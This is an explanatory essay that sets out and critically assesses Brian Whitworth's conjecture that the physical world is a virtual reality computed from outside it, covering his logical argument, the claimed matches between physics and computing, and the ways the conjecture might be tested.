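# Brian Whitworth's conjecture that the physical world is a virtual reality

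## What Whitworth proposed, and the argument that the processing must lie outside the world

The virtual reality conjecture is the claim that the physical world exists only because information processing outside it keeps producing it, much as a computer keeps producing the picture on its screen. Brian Whitworth, an information systems researcher at Massey University in New Zealand, proposed it in December 2007 as a hypothesis for scientists to evaluate. Part of his case is a logical argument that the processing must lie outside the physical world. The rest, which he called circumstantial evidence, is a list of matches between physics and computing, such as the speed limit of light and the randomness of quantum events.

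Whitworth's *The physical world as a virtual reality* (2007) appeared in Massey University's journal, *Research Letters in the Information and Mathematical Sciences*, with the subtitle "a prima facie case", a legal term for evidence strong enough to call for an answer. The University of Auckland's Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science also issued the paper as research report CDMTCS-316, and Whitworth posted it on the preprint server arXiv, under computer science, in January 2008. *The emergence of the physical world from information processing* (2010) restates the case at greater length and gives the fullest statement of the logic. *The Virtual Reality Conjecture* (2011) condenses the case and ends with Whitworth's replies to readers' comments.

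Whitworth's conjecture belongs to digital physics, a family of proposals that the universe is at bottom information or computation. The idea goes back to Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who had a digital computer running years before ENIAC. According to American Scientist's *Computational Creationism*, Zuse conjectured that the universe might fundamentally be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each keep updating by a fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin took up the idea, and the physicist John Wheeler gave it the slogan "it from bit", meaning that things somehow derive from information. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing, holds that the universe is a quantum computer because, as Max Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) explains, the structure of quantum field theory is mathematically equivalent to that of a quantum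 computer spread out in space. In Lloyd's view, nobody had to design this computer.

Lloyd holds that the universe itself is the computer, while Whitworth places the computer outside the universe. Whitworth admits that this stronger view has few supporters. He names Fredkin as one, but doesn't name anyone in mainstream physics.

### Objective, virtual and local reality

Whitworth defines an objective reality as one that exists by itself and needs nothing outside it, and a virtual reality as one that exists only because information processing outside it produces it. Information here means choosing one value from a set of available values, and processing means transforming such values. If the processing stopped, a virtual world would vanish at once. Whitworth proposes that nothing inside the physical universe exists by itself. This replaces what the physicist Lee Smolin treats as a first principle,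 that nothing exists outside the physical universe. Whitworth thinks it follows that the reality containing ours has at least one more dimension than ours, as a flat screen needs a three-dimensional room to stand in.

None of this makes the world fake to the people in it. A blow in a computer game does nothing to the player's body, but to the virtual man who takes the blow, it is as real as events get. The blow, his body and his pain all have the same make-up, so stubbing a virtual toe would still hurt. Whitworth extends the thought to ordinary matter: a table is solid to a hand because both consist of atoms, while a neutrino flies through it as if it were a ghost. He calls a world that is real from within but depends on something outside it a local reality. Its inhabitants could not tell it from an objective one by how it feels. (The example takes for granted that a virtual man could feel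 anything, which one of the critics below denies.)

Whitworth rejects two older ideas that readers tend to mistake for his conjecture. One is the premise of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep human bodies in vats and feed their brains a false world. The vats and the machines are physical, so the simulation runs inside a real physical world. Whitworth calls his conjecture "the *opposite idea*", since the vats, the brains and the machines would also be output of the processing.

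The other idea is that the world is a dream of the mind. Whitworth first attributed this view to Bishop Berkeley, though by 2011 he conceded that Berkeley was probably subtler than his critics claimed. Samuel Johnson is supposed to have answered Berkeley by kicking a stone. Whitworth agrees that something real exists apart from us and lies behind the stone, but he denies that it is physical.

### From calculable to calculated

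Whitworth distinguishes three hypotheses about how processing might connect to physics:

- The calculable universe: processing *could* calculate physical reality.
- The calculating universe: the universe uses processing in some of its own operations.
- The calculated universe: processing outside physical reality produces all of it.

The last of these is the conjecture. Gordon McCabe, who writes on the philosophy of physics, draws a distinction in *Universe creation on a computer* (2004) that helps separate it from the calculating universe. In his account, the cosmologist John Barrow pictured the laws of nature as software and matter as the hardware that runs it, whereas the physicist Frank Tipler pictured matter as part of the software. In Tipler's picture, an electron would be a data object, the Dirac equation that governs it would be an algorithm acting on that object, and no one in the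 program could reach the hardware.

Whitworth's argument that the processing must lie outside proceeds by elimination:

1. Physics behaves like a computation. All known physics is calculable, and treating the universe as a processor seems to explain some of it.
2. If processing produces the physical world, the processor is either the physical world itself or something else.
3. A universe cannot output itself.
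4. So either the processor lies outside the physical world, or nothing produces the world by processing and it is objective.

He supports the third step by arguing that a computer cannot print itself out, that processing located in space and time cannot have created them, and that anything that created itself would have had to exist before it did so. He also asks what the input and output of such a computer would be, for example what the sun takes in and puts out. He thinks the hidden dimensions of string theory do not help. If they began with the big bang, they cannot have caused it, and if they did not, they lie beyond the physical world, which is where he proposes the processing takes place.

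### Can a universe output itself?

The comparison with printing fails if taken literally, because a program can print its own complete text without an infinite regress. One half of the program stores the text of the other half as data. The other half uses that data twice, first to print the line that stores it and then to print the instructions. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) presents the two halves as machines called Alice and Bob, which in effect print each other. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem gives the general result that, for any computable operation on a program's text, some program performs that operation on its own text.

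Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applied the theorem to whole universes. (The *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published the paper in November 2025.) He divides a universe into a computer, whose memory starts with contents n, and everything else, which starts in state w. A rule g gives the state of the whole after any number of time steps. He then assumes that g is computable, and that the computer inside the universe can run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. Under those assumptions Kleene's theorem supplies, for any future time t, a program n\* such that

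running n\* on w gives g(t, w, n\*).

The right-hand side is the state of the entire universe at time t, including the computer running n\*. The same program works whatever state the rest of the universe starts in, and it always halts.

The computer always finishes later than the moment it is calculating, which matters for Whitworth. If it had finished by time t, its memory at t would have to hold a full record of the universe at t, including both the memory's own contents and the state of everything else. This is impossible because the record would be longer than the contents of the memory holding it. So the universe never holds a complete record of its present state, only of a past one. Wolpert describes a mild form of cheating that satisfies his definition, in which the computer copies the starting state of its surroundings, counts up to t, notes its own state, and afterwards works out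 what the rest of the universe had been doing.

McCabe points out that if a universe has only finitely many possible states, any computer inside it has fewer, and so cannot have a separate state for each state of the whole. Wolpert avoids this problem by letting the computer's memory grow without limit, but he does not claim that our universe meets his conditions. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) is closer to Whitworth's view. It finds several constraints that prevent anyone from simulating our universe exactly from within, but none that rules out an outside simulation of a universe that behaves like ours.

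Wolpert's result answers Whitworth's analogy but not the claim behind it, which concerns what keeps a world in existence. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* points out that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but that it can contain a description of itself. The self-simulating computer contains only a description. If it were switched off, the universe around it would carry on, whereas a virtual reality in Whitworth's sense would disappear with its processor. Wolpert does go further in his philosophical remarks, where he holds that the simulated people and the people running the simulation would be equally real, and that no experiment could tell us which we are. But his proof starts from a universe that already has its law and its computer, neither of which comes from the program, and he says he is setting questions of ontology aside.

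So the argument is left with the principle that nothing brings itself into being. The principle is respectable, but it doesn't come from computer science, and people who believe in a calculating universe can accept it. In Zuse's automaton, no cell outputs the whole grid. Each state of the grid is the input to the rule, and the next state is the output. Lloyd says much the same of his quantum computer. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes summarize its output as reality in real time in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*. On that account, the sun's output is the sun a moment later. Whitworth would ask how the sequence began, which is a fair question but just as hard to answer for a universe that computes nothing.

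The physicist David Deutsch says of the universe that "it is a universal computer, and there is nothing outside it." Such a universe needs nothing beyond itself, so by Whitworth's own definition it is an objective reality. His elimination therefore reclassifies the calculating universe as an objective reality rather than ruling it out. The argument does establish that if processing produces everything physical, the processor isn't physical, but this follows almost from the meaning of the words alone.

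The final choice between two options also leaves out a third. "Needs nothing outside itself" and "exists by processing outside itself" exclude each other, as Whitworth says, but a world could instead depend on something outside it that does no processing. Evidence against objective reality would therefore not by itself be evidence for a processor.

### From "could calculate" to "does calculate"

The argument therefore depends on its first step, and Whitworth is open about how he reaches it. If the world is calculable, he writes, then it could be calculating, and if it is calculating, it could be calculated. But a universe can be calculable without being calculated, even though any calculated universe must be calculable. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without the planet doing any calculation. A contributor to AskPhilosophers makes the same point with a simulation that could, in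 principle, be worked out by hand. If graduate students did all the arithmetic, nobody would conclude that the particles or pathogens in the model were really graduate students doing arithmetic.

To move from a calculable universe to a calculating one, Whitworth argues that a calculating universe would be unlikely if computer simulations of physics had no value, and that they do have value. But the simulations would be expected to succeed equally well if the universe were merely calculable, so their success can't favour either hypothesis over the other.

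Even calculability is less secure than Whitworth suggests. He bases it on the Church–Turing thesis, which originally concerned what a person could work out by following mechanical rules. It is a further claim that physical processes stay within the same limits. Wolpert reports endless argument over whether this is true of our universe, and notes that researchers have designed contrived theoretical systems that no computer could predict. If the claim holds, he adds, no experiment could rule out that everything we measure is the output of a program. That would make the conjecture possible, but no more likely.

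Whitworth seems to accept this. He writes that nobody will even consider the calculated universe, given its "existential cost", unless it explains what nothing else can. He uses logic to narrow the options and must rely on physics to persuade readers.

### Objections to an outside processor

Deutsch objects that if the physical world is a virtual reality, we have "no means of understanding the hardware upon which that software is running", and so no way to understand the real physics of reality. Whitworth replies that this assumes that the containing reality uses hardware like ours and that everything real must be open to our understanding. He says his theory is about this world, and he does not claim to describe the other one.

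This answers the charge of impossibility, since a truth can be beyond our reach, but it is hard to reconcile with his method. In the 2007 paper he explicitly assumed that information processing operates in the same way in all worlds, and the matches with physics depend on that assumption. A top speed in our world is evidence of a processor only if processors elsewhere have limits like those of ours. Whitworth can't both disclaim all knowledge of the hardware and infer how it behaves from our own machines. One commenter raised a related objection, that an outside processor nobody can examine might as well be God. Whitworth replied that the theory implies something beyond the physical universe without presuming to define it, and that its nature was "not my problem".

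A second objection came from a referee for a British physics journal that rejected the work. Whitworth does not name the journal. The referee wrote that virtual reality as we know it runs on computers, and computers obey the laws of physics, so one must ask what physics governs the computer behind the world. That, the referee said, puts us "back to first base as they say". Whitworth called this circular because the referee was trying to refute a theory by assuming what it denies, that only the physical exists. By his account, the editor's answer amounted to "you write, we decide".

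Whitworth is right that the referee's objection is circular if it was meant as a disproof. A milder version is not circular. Every case of processing anyone has observed took place in a physical thing, so it is fair to ask what "processing" means without one. Whitworth answers that processing is defined as transforming information, and that this definition mentions no physical base. He adds that classical computing needs such a base while quantum computing does not, which is strange, since the quantum computers people build are also physical apparatus.

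McCabe's objection is more fundamental, because he grants the outside computer and argues that a world still could not exist on it. Each bit in a digital computer's memory is a circuit whose two logical states correspond to different voltages, and many exact electrical conditions count as the same logical state. A row of bits stands for a number only because someone has adopted a convention for reading it that way, and the number stands for an air pressure or a wind speed only by a further convention. A simulated tornado is therefore a tornado only to someone who knows the conventions, and is in itself a process in circuitry. McCabe concludes that a digital simulation cannot exist as anything else, and that nobody could live in one.

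Whitworth's 2010 paper quotes McCabe with approval on whether the hypothesis can be refuted, but does not address this objection. McCabe allowed that an analog simulation could in principle exist as a universe, because it can be objectively related to the thing it represents. Whitworth can use this exception at most partly. He concedes that the outside processor might be analog, but insists that its output must be digital, because information is a choice among a finite number of options.

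He could also say that the inhabitants do the interpreting, since he holds that the things in a virtual world register one another. But the inhabitants are patterns in the same memory, and on McCabe's view those patterns are inhabitants only if a reader interprets them that way. The 2011 paper suggests a different answer. In it, the outside reality observes itself through the physical world, and "consciousness is not a recent acquisition but what began it all". The outside reality would then be the reader, but this would mean that processing alone does not make a world, and that the conjecture needs a mind outside the universe as well as a processor.

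## The evidence from physics: light, randomness, the big bang and the rest

Logic alone doesn't rule out the conjecture or make it more likely than its rivals, so the case for it depends on how closely physics resembles computing. In 2007, Whitworth listed eleven resemblances.

| In a virtual world | In physics |
|---|---|
| The world starts from nothing with an influx of information | The big bang |
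| Digital output has a smallest unit | Light comes in photons; space and time may also have minimum amounts |
| The processor limits the rate of events | Nothing travels faster than light |
| The processor is equally close to every pixel | Entangled particles act together at any distance |
| A busy network slows down | Time slows near massive bodies and at high speed |
| A stable system must not lose information | Energy, charge and other quantities are conserved |
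| Calculations repeated everywhere must be simple | Physical laws have simple formulas |
| The processor can generate random choices | Quantum events are random |
| Calculating one property may displace another | A particle's position and momentum can't both be exact |
| The same code produces identical objects | Every electron is like every other |
| Motion is a series of frames | Quantum systems jump between states |

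Whitworth concedes that "individually none of the above short points is convincing", but thinks that together they make a circumstantial case. He puts more weight on the big bang and the speed of light, which he says an objective reality cannot explain.

A resemblance is evidence only if it is more likely in a virtual world than in an objective one, and several of these resemblances are not obviously more likely in a virtual world. Physicists derive the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of nature stay the same over time, whereas computer games conserve very little, since a program can give a player new ammunition at any time. Quantum field theory already explains why electrons are identical by treating them all as ripples in one field. Whitworth's list also shrank from twelve entries in 2010 to ten in 2011, when he left out conservation and the simplicity of physical laws.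 He himself warns that choosing facts to fit a theory is bias, and proposes to derive the core of physics from processing instead.

### The speed of light as a processing limit

Whitworth says he became interested in the subject when he asked why the universe has a maximum speed. Einstein deduced the limit from how the world behaves, but Whitworth thinks this doesn't explain what stops things from going faster. The speed of an ordinary wave depends on the elasticity and inertia of its medium, and empty space seems to have neither. He concludes that light travels through a processing network, which is idle wherever space is empty. In his 2010 version, a photon consists of processing that each node passes to the next, at a speed of "one grid node per processing cycle".

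Whitworth (2010), in *Simulating Space and Time*, takes the Planck length as the size of a pixel and the Planck time as the interval between refreshes. This seems to allow a striking check, because dividing the Planck length by the Planck time gives 299,792 kilometres per second, exactly the speed of light. But the definitions guarantee that result:

Planck length = √(ħG/c³)

Planck time = √(ħG/c⁵)

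Here ħ is the constant of quantum theory, G is the constant of gravity and c is the speed of light. The division cancels ħ and G, leaving c. The same check would succeed whatever the speed of light, so it is not evidence for or against pixels.

A refresh rate does not limit speed by itself. A game can draw a character at the left edge of the screen in one frame and at the right edge in the next. Speed is limited only if each node can affect just its immediate neighbours in each cycle. Cellular automata have a top speed for this reason, but an objective world would have one too if influences spread from each place to its neighbours at a finite rate.

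Whitworth also needs the processor to be exempt from the light-speed limit. He explains entanglement by saying that a program can instantly change any pixels, however far apart they are. His model limits transfers between nodes but not the link between a program and its nodes. This is consistent, but it means the processor can account for both a speed limit and apparent exceptions to it. It also doesn't obviously explain why nobody can use entangled particles to send a message faster than light, given that a program has instant access to every pixel.

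Relativity poses a deeper problem for a fixed screen. Suppose light crosses one node of the screen per cycle, and a spaceship moves right at half a node per cycle. A light pulse going right gains half a node per cycle on the ship, while a pulse going left separates from it by one and a half. With ordinary rulers and clocks, the crew could use this difference to work out their speed relative to the screen. The screen would therefore define a true state of rest for the whole universe. According to relativity, no experiment can find such a state, since all steadily moving observers measure the same speed of light. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for a difference in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion and found none.

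Whitworth accepts that this result ruled out a physical ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light, but he proposes a "non-physical" one. To explain why it does not define a state of rest, he points out that pixels in a game have no fixed nodes. An avatar walking through a forest can stay at the centre of the screen while the forest scrolls behind it, so it moves relative to the trees but not to the screen.

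This shows that nobody could identify the nodes by watching things move past each other, but it doesn't explain why the avatar and someone standing among the trees would measure the same speed for the same pulse of light. If nodes keep stable positions, the grid has a state of rest, and something must shrink rulers and slow clocks by exactly the right amount to hide it. If they don't, "one node per cycle" no longer translates into a speed. Wolfram (2015), who also favours a computational account of physics, describes the same difficulty in *What Is Spacetime, Really?*, recalling that it wasn't clear how discrete space could fit with special relativity.

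### Slowed time as a busy network

Whitworth suggests that time slows down for the same reason that online videos slow down when a local server is busy. Processing the extra matter in a massive body, or the extra movement of a fast object, leaves the network fewer cycles for the events by which we measure time.

Whitworth argues that the grid is a distributed network whose nodes can slow by different amounts, so the inhabitants can detect a slowdown by comparing clocks afterwards. If one computer ran the whole world, nobody inside would notice it slowing, because their clocks and thoughts would slow too. He applies this to Einstein's story of the twins, in which one twin travels for a year at nearly the speed of light and returns to find his brother aged eighty. On Whitworth's account, the traveller's movement used so much processing that the grid could run only one year of events for him.

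The 2007 paper goes far enough to allow a calculation. It calls it reasonable that the processing for space and time together "adds up to the local processing available". Suppose an object moves at 0.6 of the speed of light. If movement uses 0.6 of a fixed budget, 0.4 is left for time, and a clock on board should run at 0.4 of its normal rate. Relativity gives a different figure:

clock rate = √(1 − v²/c²) = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8

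What adds up to one is the squares of the two quantities, 0.36 and 0.64.

The gap is enormous at everyday speeds. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second would lose about 72 thousandths of a second a day under a plain shared budget. Relativity predicts a loss of about 30 billionths of a second from its speed relative to the ground. Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world in a test they reported in 1972, and the clocks shifted by less than a millionth of a second. (Whitworth's 2007 paper dates the flight to 1962, and it dates Maxwell's equations, which are from the 1860s, to 1900. Neither slip affects the argument.)

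When programs share a processor, their shares of its cycles simply add up to the total. Whitworth could get the right answer at every speed by saying that the squares of the two shares add up to the budget instead, but he would have to take that rule from relativity, and the comparison with a busy server would no longer explain anything.

Also, when two spaceships pass each other at constant speed, each crew measures the other's clock as running slow, but two parts of a network can't each be busier than the other. By 2011 Whitworth was saying that the rocket's acceleration uses up the processing. Acceleration distinguishes the twin who turned around from the twin who stayed at home, but it doesn't determine the size of the age gap between them. If the traveller coasts for twice as long at the same speed, with the same turnaround, the age gap from the coasting doubles.

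Whitworth also attributes the slowing of light in glass to load, since the grid has to process the glass as well as the light. But light travels more slowly in alcohol than in water, even though alcohol is less dense. Load would therefore have to depend on something other than the amount of matter, which Whitworth would need to specify.

### Randomness and Bell's theorem

Quantum theory gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, but not the exact time of the decay. Einstein hoped that hidden variables, unobserved properties that fix the result in advance, would remove the randomness. Whitworth attributes the randomness to the outside processor and predicts that nobody will ever find hidden variables. In 2010 he goes further and says that experiments on entangled particles have already falsified objective reality.

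What those experiments exclude follows from a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. Imagine a source that sends one particle to Alice and its partner to Bob, who is far away. Each of them chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives either +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry instructions that settle every possible answer in advance. Write A₁ and A₂ for Alice's two answers, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Now consider this combination:

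S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. S is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average must lie between −2 and +2 whatever mixture of instructions the source sends out. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but they can estimate the average of each product from many pairs, provided their choices are independent of the instructions.

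*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) shows that quantum theory predicts an S of 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable measurements on entangled particles. Experiments agree with quantum theory. The most careful ones place the measurements too far apart for light to travel between them in time, detect a high proportion of the particles and choose the settings independently. According to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), these precautions are meant to exclude every known classical explanation.

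*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the theorem, at least one of which must be false:

- Realism: properties that exist before the measurement determine its result.
- Locality: the result in one place does not depend on the setting chosen at a distant place.
- Freedom of choice: experimenters can choose settings independently of the hidden variables.

The experiments therefore rule out local hidden variables, but they don't show which assumption fails. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof and the results* (2026) denies that the theorem establishes any faster-than-light influence, because one can give up realism rather than locality, for example by accepting that some events are irreducibly random.

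"Realism" in this list is a much narrower idea than Whitworth's objective reality, because a world can lack predetermined measurement results and still depend on nothing outside itself. Whitworth partly acknowledges this gap when, soon after declaring objective reality falsified, he writes that "one or both" of locality and realism must be wrong. If only locality is wrong, an objective world can still have definite properties.

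Two well-known accounts of quantum theory show how an objective world can survive Bell's theorem, and neither requires a processor. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. The motion of one particle can depend on where distant particles are at that moment, so the theory has hidden variables but is not local. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs in its own branch of reality, so no single result has to be selected. By 2011 Whitworth accepted that many-worlds is a consistent rival to his own view. He rejects it as extravagant because it multiplies universes, but that objection does not falsify it.

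The outside processor looks a lot like a non-local hidden variable. *The Light of Existence* (Whitworth, 2010) describes a photon as a program whose copies spread across many nodes. When the copies reach a detector and overload several nodes, the photon appears at the first node to gain access to the program. The result is random "to us" because we have no access to these exchanges between programs and nodes. So something unobserved determines the result, and for entangled photons a single merged program does so at both ends. Bell's theorem permits this, just as it permits Bohm's theory. Whitworth's prediction that nobody will find hidden variables holds only if "hidden variables" means physical properties carried by the particles.

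He could avoid this by saying that the processor makes a truly random choice at each measurement. But then the uncaused event he finds impossible in an objective world still happens, only outside the world. An ordinary random number function doesn't help either, because anyone who knew its formula and starting value could predict every result.

### What a quantum world costs to compute

Whitworth also compares quantum measurement to a common way that computer games save computation. A computer draws a room only when a player looks into it, and perhaps our world is likewise calculated only on demand. Quantum uncertainty could come from a similar saving, if position and momentum share the same memory.

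Quantum systems are generally thought to require exponentially more computing resources to simulate on ordinary computers than classical ones. Describing 300 classical switches takes 300 bits. A general description of 300 quantum particles with two states each needs a number for every combination of states, and there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Whitworth himself cites Seth Lloyd's point that a conventional computer would run out of memory on a few hundred atoms. Some quantum systems can be simulated with shortcuts, but a programmer who wanted to save effort would do much better with a world of Newtonian particles.

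Whitworth answers that the grid does quantum processing. A quantum computer could do the job with far less computation, but the strangeness of our world would then come from a processor that is already strange in the same way. Calculating things only when they are viewed also saves far less processing in his later papers. In *The Light of Existence*, a photon's copies take every available path, and the system has to calculate all of them before one result becomes physical. In the 2010 revision of the original argument, every quantum interaction counts as a view, so everything is always viewing everything else, and calculating on demand would save nothing.

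Known physics is also awkward to put on a grid because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, theories that distinguish left from right acquire an unwanted extra symmetry there. These theories include the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Physicists have made progress on ways around the problem, such as simulating a theory with an extra dimension that has the desired theory on its boundary. Aaronson adds that the difficulty may show only how hard present theories are to simulate, since the final theory might be easier or harder. So it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it counts against the idea that physics looks as though someone had designed it to run on a grid.

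### The big bang as a start-up

Whitworth regards the big bang as one of his two strongest cases. He argues that an objective universe should simply exist, as in the steady state theory, which held that the universe has always looked much the same. But astronomers found that the universe had a beginning. Every virtual world has one too, because a processor must start it up, which also starts the world's own space and time. To someone inside, the world would seem to have come from nothing, although the computer existed before it. He concludes that the big bang was when our universe "was booted up".

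The evidence for the big bang shows that the universe was once much hotter and denser and has been expanding for about 14 billion years. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a faint radiation reaches us from every direction. This evidence is strong, but it doesn't show that nothing came before the hot, dense state. When physicists use general relativity to calculate further back in time, the density eventually becomes infinite, which most of them take as a sign that the theory has broken down. Going further would require a theory that combines gravity with quantum physics.

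An objective universe could therefore have had a big bang without having come from nothing. The 2007 paper mentions one such model in its opening pages, the cyclic-ekpyrotic model, in which two three-dimensional worlds collide and separate in an eternal cycle and the big bang is only the latest collision. Even if the universe did have a first moment, that would not show that something outside it caused it. A universe that exists for a finite time, with no earlier time in which a cause could act, is strange but not contradictory.

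Some of Whitworth's puzzles about the big bang come from picturing it as an explosion at one point in a space that already existed. He asks why the background radiation is still all around us rather than far away at the edge of the universe. He answers in *Simulating Space and Time* that space curves back on itself, so the radiation has circled the universe, perhaps many times. Standard cosmology has no such puzzle, because the early universe released the radiation everywhere and we keep receiving it from places farther and farther away.

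The comparison with booting up also predicts less than it seems to. Whitworth says only that there is no logical reason why all the initial information could not point to a single location. So the conjecture allows a big bang, but it would just as easily have allowed a universe that started out full of old galaxies, as many games open on a finished landscape with forests and ruined castles. It doesn't clearly require a start at all, since a processor that had always been running could sustain a virtual world with an infinite past.

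In Whitworth's account, the grid that does the processing already existed when a single node "somehow" split apart and produced the first light. The damage spread through the grid in a chain reaction, which stopped once the expansion of space had weakened it enough. This gives the big bang a cause, but it doesn't explain where the grid came from or why the node split. If the grid also had a beginning, it needs a cause by the same reasoning that Whitworth applies to the universe. If it has always existed and depends on nothing else, then something can simply exist, and he needs a further reason why the physical universe, or whatever physical state preceded the big bang, could not.

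## Whether the conjecture can be tested

Nobody inside a virtual world could observe the processor running it, so any test has to be indirect. In his 2010 paper, Whitworth argues that scientists never prove a theory in isolation but choose the more probable of rival hypotheses, here that the physical world is an objective reality or that it is a virtual one. He imagines characters in the computer game The Sims beginning to think. They couldn't perceive the program that runs them, but they could conceive of it, work out how a virtual world ought to behave, and compare that with what they saw.

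Whitworth plans to derive physics from processing and "follow the logic" until it contradicts observation, to avoid picking facts that fit. He expects a contradiction to appear soon if the conjecture is false. He criticises Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata because a researcher who picks both the programs and the features they imitate can always find a match.

### What the matches are worth

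Whitworth offers readers four verdicts on the matches between physics and computing:

- Spurious: with suitable assumptions, a model can fit anything. This is less likely if the assumptions are few and reasonable.
- Coincidence: the matches are luck. This is less likely if they are many and detailed.
- Useful: thinking of the world as processing gives physicists new ideas.
- True: the world probably is virtual. This is more likely if the conjecture explains and predicts what objective reality can't.

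He thinks the evidence points towards the last of these, and he appeals to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory. Bertrand Russell used the razor in 1912 against the idea that life is a dream. Whitworth replies that after a century of modern physics it "cuts the other way". He asks whether it is simpler that a universe arose from nothing or that someone booted up a virtual one, and that empty space limits the speed of light or that a processor does.

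These questions leave out most of the assumptions that the virtual option requires. It needs a processor, a program and a reality to contain them, and it does not explain their origin or the processor's speed. Whitworth also says that the equations of physics would stay the same if the conjecture were true. In that case the program must contain everything the equations contain, and the processor is an additional assumption.

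Probability theory gives a rule for how much each match should count:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of the match in a virtual world ÷ chance of the match in an objective world)

Finding features that are equally likely in a virtual world and a non-virtual one doesn't change the odds that our world is virtual, whether there is one such feature or eleven, because the ratio of the two likelihoods is one for each feature.

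Physicists knew every item on Whitworth's list before he drew it up, but known facts can still support a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's explanation in 1915 was powerful evidence because general relativity gave the right figure (43 seconds of arc per century) with nothing to adjust. Whitworth's comparison of slowed clocks to a busy server gives no such figure, and its simplest version gives a wrong one. The list also leaves out mismatches, such as the crashes and rounding errors that occur in computers but that nobody has observed in physics.

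Whitworth could still win the argument about simplicity. The Standard Model contains about twenty numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory supplies them. If a few principles of processing yielded those numbers, the conjecture would explain a great deal relative to what it assumes.

### The grid, and a derivation of E = mc²

Whitworth attempts such a derivation with the grid, whose basic unit of work is a fixed cycle of values, half positive and half negative. When a node runs the whole cycle by itself, the values add up to zero, which in this model is empty space. If two nodes share the cycle, each shows one half and then the other, and the result is light of the shortest possible wavelength. Sharing the cycle among more nodes produces light of longer wavelength and lower energy.

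According to Whitworth, a photon is a program spread over many nodes, and a detector registers it when overloaded nodes restart. Matter comes from a restart that never ends. An electron forms when two photons of the shortest wavelength meet head-on and fill a channel of the grid, which then overloads and restarts in a permanent loop.

A footnote in the 2011 paper shows what his derivations are like. He defines mass, m, as the number of values the program sets. He defines the energy of the cycle as the rate at which it sets them "over a node distance", and writes this as m × L/T, where L is the Planck length and T the Planck time. Since L/T is the speed of light, c, this comes to mc. The photon's processing also moves forward at the speed of light, so he multiplies by c again:

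E = m × (L/T) × c = mc²

The result depends on the second multiplication, and it isn't clear why forward movement should multiply the energy rather than add to it. The result was also close to inevitable, because mass times speed squared, perhaps with a plain number in front, is the only combination of one mass and one speed that has the units of energy.

Whitworth writes in the main text that Einstein's equation "follows directly", but in a footnote he says that his derivation is "not a proof", that Einstein supplied one, and that the derivation shows only that the equation is compatible with the model. The footnote seems right. Deriving the electron's actual mass would have been far more impressive, because the model could have predicted the wrong value.

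No measurement can distinguish the conjecture from ordinary physics where the two share the same equations. A test has to come from something Whitworth adds or forbids, and his papers contain three candidates: uncomputable physics, continuous or infinite space, and the collision of extremely energetic light.

### Uncomputable physics

Whitworth wrote in 2007 that the world can't be virtual if anything in nature does what no computation can do. The standard example of such a task is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop or run for ever. A physical system that could always solve this problem would refute the conjecture, at least if the processor running the virtual world is like our computers.

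Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claimed to rule out a simulated universe without finding such a system. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the final theory of physics is a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for drawing conclusions. It is consistent and can express arithmetic.
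2. By Kurt Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language have no proof in the system. Related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin show that it can't define its own truth or settle statements above a certain complexity.
3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Physics therefore needs a further, non-algorithmic layer, a "truth predicate" that certifies the facts that no proof can reach.
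5. A simulation only runs an algorithm, so it would leave that layer out.

They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they have confused what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because the next step requires only the rules and the present state. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, one would have to show that nature must solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next.

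A blog post, *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, disputes the step from logic to black holes. Gödel's unprovable sentences are self-referential statements of arithmetic, and Faizal and colleagues don't show how to translate one into a fact about a black hole. The post also objects that the truth predicate is an oracle, a device that gives answers without computing them. Assuming that nature contains one already assumes that nature isn't computable, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

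Neither reply is by a prominent physicist, and Redden wrote his as a personal project, but both are right about the logic. The best physical evidence that Faizal and colleagues cite is a theorem about the spectral gap, the smallest energy that can lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. No algorithm can decide for every material of a certain kind whether it has a gap. But the theorem concerns idealised materials of infinite size. A computer with enough time could calculate the gap of any finite piece, so this result too is a limit on answering a general question.

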